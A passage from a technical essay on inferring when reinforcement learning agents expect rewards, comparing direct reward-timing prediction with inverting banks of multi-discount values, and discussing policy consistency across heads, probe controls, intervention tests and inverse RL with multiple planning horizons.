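With four possible actions, TRD needs 404 outputs and the bank needs 32. The difference is modest in a deep network, where the outputs share the layers below them, but with separate tables TRD needs about twelve times as much memory. De Asis and colleagues show how to reduce the computation by adding up n real rewards before using a learned value. For 100 steps and n = 10, this takes 19 operations per step instead of 100, but the profile then shows reward only in blocks of ten steps.

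The table assumes the same error in every output, which makes direct prediction look more accurate at long delays than it is likely to be. The output for step 99 depends on the output for step 98 at the next state, and so on down the chain. If the network adds an error of 0.001 at each link, always in the same direction, an undiscounted prediction for step 99 is wrong by 0.1. A value at γ = 0.99 accumulates as much error, and inversion may then magnify it. *Predicting the future with a scale-invariant temporal memory for the past* (2021) avoids the chain by computing the prediction for each delay separately.

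TRD's remainder, which covers rewards beyond the last step, can be large. With a reward of 1 at every step, it holds 36.6 of the total value of 100, an amount that fixed horizons leave out. But late rewards don't affect the earlier entries in either method. For the profile (0, 1, 0, 2), TRD with N = 3 and γ = 0.9 gives 0, 0.9 and 0, with a remainder of 1.46. By contrast, inverting three values assuming no reward after step 2 gave (0.63, −1.86, 4.2).

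A middle way is to learn fixed-horizon values with complex discounts, which De Asis and colleagues point out would give the exact discrete Fourier transform of the expected rewards. These discounts rotate a reward's weight at each step instead of shrinking it. Inverting the transform only averages the values, so errors of 0.001 in the values lead to errors of 0.001 or less in the recovered rewards. The large errors from inverting an ordinary bank therefore come from its real discounts between 0 and 1, not from inversion itself. But 100 steps still take 100 numbers, so this method loses the bank's advantage of using fewer numbers than steps. *State Sequences Prediction via Fourier Transform for Representation Learning* (2023) trains a network on a similar transform of future states, but to improve the network's internal description rather than to read timing.

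For an artificial agent and delays of up to about a hundred steps, direct prediction is usually better because it can separate neighbouring rewards and the extra outputs add little computation. If the agent must stay unchanged, a separate predictor is safer than retraining, since a retrained agent may not count as the same agent. A bank of values at many discounts makes more sense when the agent already has one, or when rewards may lie thousands of steps away and rough timing is enough. A builder could also combine the two by predicting the next 20 rewards directly and learning the value of later rewards at several discounts.

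With a good simulator, an observer may need neither method. *TalkToAgent* (2025) runs the agent forward in simulation and records when the rewards come. It uses simulation instead of TRD or Ruggeri and colleagues' method on the grounds that both require a retrained agent, although Ruggeri and colleagues' method trains only a separate predictor. Its simulation follows the single most probable future, so it can miss a reward that comes in a minority of runs.

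No one appears to have compared direct prediction with an inverted bank. A fair test would fix one policy, train both methods on the same experience and check each profile against the rewards that follow. It should also include a version in which both methods have the same number of outputs. With only eight outputs each, TRD would have to cover the 100 steps in blocks of about 14 plus a remainder, and a bank might then predict the timing of early rewards better.

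## Whose expectations does the readout report?

Inversion turns any list of values into a reward profile, even if the values describe different policies. Before concluding that an agent expects reward at the times in the profile, an observer has to check that all the values describe the same policy and that they are the agent's own, not the output of a network trained to watch it. These checks don't establish whether the agent acts on the timing.

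### When each head has its own favourite path

Suppose an agent at a fork can take a short path, which gives a reward of 4 immediately, or a long path, which gives 10 after two steps. The long path is worth 10γ², so it becomes the better choice at discounts above about 0.63:

| γ | Short path | Long path | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

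If each head gives the value of the path that is best at its own discount, the observer gets the last column. Inverting these three values gives the profile (11.8, −30, 28.75), which fits them exactly but includes a loss of 30, even though neither path contains a loss.

An observer who knows that losses are impossible might search only non-negative profiles and allow rewards later than step 2. One plausible-looking profile that fits has rewards of 3.83 immediately, 3.40 at step 5 and 4.26 at step 6. No policy could produce it, even one that picks a path at random, because neither path has a reward at step 5 or 6.

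The checks on the shape of the value curve don't catch this. The values rise with γ and curve upwards, and the formula for a single reward gives a delay of 0.6 steps for the first pair of discounts and 2.0 for the second, so the delay rises as it should. When rewards are never negative, each path's curve passes these checks, and taking the higher of two such curves at each γ always gives a curve that passes them too. The TD error does reveal the problem, as long as the observer computes it with the action the agent actually takes next.

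The problem is easy to fix at the fork itself, because agents of this type usually learn Q-values, which are separate values for each action in each state. The observer can pick one action and read every head's value for it. For the long path, these values are 2.5, 4.9 and 8.1, and inverting them gives (0, 0, 10).

One step before the fork, it is too late for that. Q-learning, the standard way to learn Q-values, moves the head with discount γₖ towards the target

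r + γₖ · maxₐ Qₖ(s′, a)

Because of the maximum, each head uses its own best next action, as the heads of *Q(γ_H)* do. The three heads therefore settle at 2, 3.43 and 7.29 one step before the fork. The agent has only one action there, so choosing an action doesn't separate the paths, which stay mixed in the heads' learned values.

The cure is to let the agent's policy choose the next action for every head:

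r + γₖ · Qₖ(s′, a*)

Here a* is the action the agent would take in s′. If the agent acts on the head at γ = 0.9, a* at the fork is the long path for all three heads, and their values one step earlier become 1.25, 3.43 and 7.29. Any two of these values now give the correct delay of 3 steps. The value at γ = 0.5 is correctly lower than before, because the agent won't take the short path. The new target needs no extra experience. If the policy is still changing, the observer can freeze it and keep training the heads until their values converge.

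### How Fedus and Masset trained their heads

Fedus and colleagues define all their values under a single policy π, and their proof that a weighted sum of these values gives the hyperbolic value depends on this. They learn the value at each discount by standard Q-learning but don't specify which head picks the next action in the targets, so it is unclear whether their ten heads describe one policy.

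The weighted sum is also wrong if each head uses the action that is best under its own discount. With k = 1, one step before the fork, the short path has a hyperbolic value of 4/2 = 2 and the long path has 10/4 = 2.5. Summing over many heads, each using the path with the higher value under its own discount, gives about 2.9, which is more than either path is worth. The error is probably smaller in the Atari agent, because most of its discounts seem to be above 0.96, and heads with such similar discounts should rarely have different best actions.

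Masset and colleagues are more explicit about their Lunar Lander agent. The head at γ = 0.99 chooses the actions, and all the other heads update the value of the action it chose. Masset and colleagues conclude that every head learns the consequences of the agent's own policy. But that also depends on which head selects the next action in the update target, and they don't specify this. If each head selects its own, its value describes one action chosen by the agent, followed by the actions that head would choose.

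None of this affects Masset and colleagues' simulated track, where the agent has no choices to make, or their virtual-reality task, where the scene moved at a set speed however much the mouse ran. But their main analysis of the mouse data pooled neurons from eight animals, so the range of discounts might come only from differences between mice. They repeated the decoding separately in the two mice with enough neurons and could still read the timing of the reward. That makes this explanation less likely, though two mice are a small sample.

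### Native, auxiliary and fitted banks

Even when all the values describe one policy, it matters whether the agent uses them to act, as it does with a native bank. The small learners of Kurth-Nelson and Redish vote on each action, and the hyperbolic agent of Fedus and colleagues adds up the values from its heads, so changing any of these values can change what the agent does. The readout then describes values that the agent uses, although the agent acts on their weighted sum and never computes the profile.

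An auxiliary bank, such as the Lunar Lander agent's 25 extra heads, is a training aid. The training loss averages the errors of all 26 heads, so the extra 25 strongly influence what the shared layers learn. But deleting them after training would not change how the agent flies. An auxiliary bank is still good evidence of what the agent's network has learned, because it learns from the same experience as the acting head and will often be wrong in the same places.

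A fitted bank is trained separately from the agent. Sherstan and colleagues, for example, trained a separate five-layer network on the recorded activity of a frozen Atari agent. This removes the policy problem, since a frozen agent follows one policy throughout, but it also weakens the link to the agent. The separate network learns from the rewards that actually came, and its hundreds of thousands of weights allow it to compute things that the agent never computed.

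The agent's own value heads and a bank fitted to new recordings can give different values when the agent is mistaken. Suppose an agent has learned that a reward of 1 comes after 2 steps, and someone then moves the reward to step 10 without letting the agent learn any more. The agent's own head at γ = 0.9 still gives 0.81. A bank fitted to new recordings gives 0.35, which is correct for the game but is not what the agent expects. To find an agent's false expectations, an observer should therefore fit the bank on recordings from before the change and then apply it to the new situation.

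Language model researchers have had the same difficulty with probes, which are small networks trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word an arbitrary label and found that popular probes could learn many of these labels too. A probe's accuracy may therefore reflect what the probe has learned more than what the model represents. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed a property from a model's activations and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They found that how easily a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model depended on it.

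Both ideas apply to a fitted bank. As a control, one could train the same five-layer network on the activations of an untrained agent, or on the screen itself. If this control predicts as well as the original network, the original's predictions show when rewards come in the game and little about the agent. A simpler reader, such as a single weighted sum for each discount, would also be less able to compute the predictions itself.

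Many language-model agents have no built-in bank, so an observer would have to fit one. OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022 with a critic that applied no discount, and the training method GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses no critic. The observer would also have to decide what counts as a step. If each token (a word or part of a word) is a step, a reward 2,000 tokens away keeps about two billionths of its weight at γ = 0.99. Counting messages or tool calls instead would make the delays short enough for a bank to handle.

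### Testing whether the timing affects behaviour

The easiest test is to move a reward. If the agent can see that the reward is now ten steps away instead of five, its profile should shift at once, and so should any behaviour that depends on the delay, such as how many small rewards it stops to collect on the way. If the move is hidden, both should stay the same until the agent relearns. This evidence would be only suggestive, because the profile and the behaviour could each respond to the sight of the reward without either depending on the other.

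Shortening the episode is a harder test. Suppose the agent at the fork learns that the episode will end after the next step, so the long path will bring no reward. An agent that acts on its stored value of 8.1 will still take the long path, while one that uses the timing will switch to the short path without further practice. The simulated agent of Tano and colleagues can correct its values, but only because its designers built in the recalculation. An ordinary agent with many heads doesn't have this step, so it could fail the test even if an observer could read the delay from its heads perfectly.

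The observer can also edit a single head to see whether the agent uses it. Lowering the value of one action at γ = 0.5 can change the choice of an agent that adds up all its heads, but not of one that acts on γ = 0.99 alone. The observer learns little about timing from this edit, because a lower value at one discount could mean a smaller reward as easily as a later one.

A better edit changes the timing and keeps the acting value fixed. Suppose an agent acts on its value at γ = 0.9 and expects a certain action to bring a reward of 1 after 2 steps. The observer changes the heads for that action to match a reward of 2.32 after 10 steps. The value at 0.9 stays the same, while the value at 0.5 drops almost to zero and the value at 0.99 more than doubles. If the agent now chooses differently, it must be using more than the acting value.

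For some agents, the architecture alone shows which heads can affect the next action. Multi-Rainbow, the version of the Atari agent that learns values at ten discount factors, chooses actions using only the head with the largest discount factor. Its other heads feed into nothing else, so editing them cannot change what it does next.

Timing could still matter earlier in such a network, which may estimate how far away a visible reward is before computing the reward's value. Suppose an observer finds activations that seem to encode this delay and edits them to add five steps. The part of the value that comes from this reward should then fall by 5% at γ = 0.99, by 41% at γ = 0.9 and by 97% at γ = 0.5. If every head changed by the right amount, and edits of the same size in random directions had no such effect, the observer would have strong evidence that the network computes its values from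 the delay. A change in the agent's choices would show that the delay also affects behaviour.

The experiments on these agents and animals don't go this far. Fedus and colleagues changed which heads control behaviour, but they trained the two agents separately and compared only their scores, so the result doesn't show whether either agent used the timing of rewards. Masset and colleagues shuffled the identities of the neurons before decoding, which destroyed the prediction of reward times. This confirms that the decoder must match each response to the right discount factor, but it doesn't test whether the mouse's brain does anything similar.

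An equivalent edit in a mouse would be to stimulate only the neurons with long horizons, or only those with short ones, and see whether the mouse starts to lick later or earlier. Targeting either group would be hard. Masset and colleagues found no significant relation between a neuron's discount and its electrode's distance from the midline, although they recorded few neurons far from the midline.

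### Impatience and expected delay

An agent can predict exactly when a reward will come and still give it little weight. In the fork from Samiei and colleagues, the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the right branch gives 200 after four steps. Two agents may predict the distant reward equally well, but one that acts on γ = 0.3 goes left, because it values the 200 at only 1.6, while one that acts on γ = 0.9 goes right.

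An observer who sees only the choice can't tell whether the agent is impatient, is mistaken about the delay, or expects a smaller reward. A patient agent with γ = 0.9 would also go left if it thought the 200 was at least 29 steps away, or if it expected a reward of no more than 15 after four steps.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. Most methods need the discount factor as an input. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) drop this requirement in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*. They consider several experts who share a reward function but plan with different, unknown discount factors. In one of their examples, some intensive care doctors take patients off ventilators more aggressively than others, which suggests that these doctors give more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition.

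Yao and colleagues' first method searches for one reward function and a separate discount for each expert, such that every expert's choices are the best available. It finds the situations where the experts' choices can be told apart, and there it maximises the smallest advantage of those choices over the alternatives. Maximising the sum of the advantages instead may give two experts the same discount even though they behave differently. For any given set of discounts, the problem is a linear programme, which can be solved exactly. Trying every combination of discounts soon becomes impractical, since 100 candidate values and three experts give a million combinations, so they use a search that concentrates on promising ones.

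A second method covers experts whose choices are partly random. Yao and colleagues prove that if the discounts assumed for these experts are wrong, either no reward function explains the behaviour or only one does, up to an added constant, and it may be the wrong one. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discounts allowed any explanation. The choices of several people who differ in patience can therefore reveal both what they want and how far ahead they plan, even when one person's choices might not.

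But the discount that such a method recovers describes how far ahead an expert values rewards, not when the expert predicts a reward will come. The method assumes that experts plan with a correct model of the world. If a doctor waits because they wrongly believe that a patient will recover next week, the method has to attribute the delay to the doctor's patience or to the rewards.

A bank can help here if the observer reads it for the action of going right. The impatient agent's policy is to go left, so the profile for the fork under that policy shows only a reward of 10. The 200 appears only in the profile for going right. If that profile shows 200 after four steps and the agent still goes left, the agent must be giving a reward four steps away less than 5% of its full weight. With a single discount, this means that γ is below 0.47. If the same agent would go right for 2,000, γ is above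 0.27.
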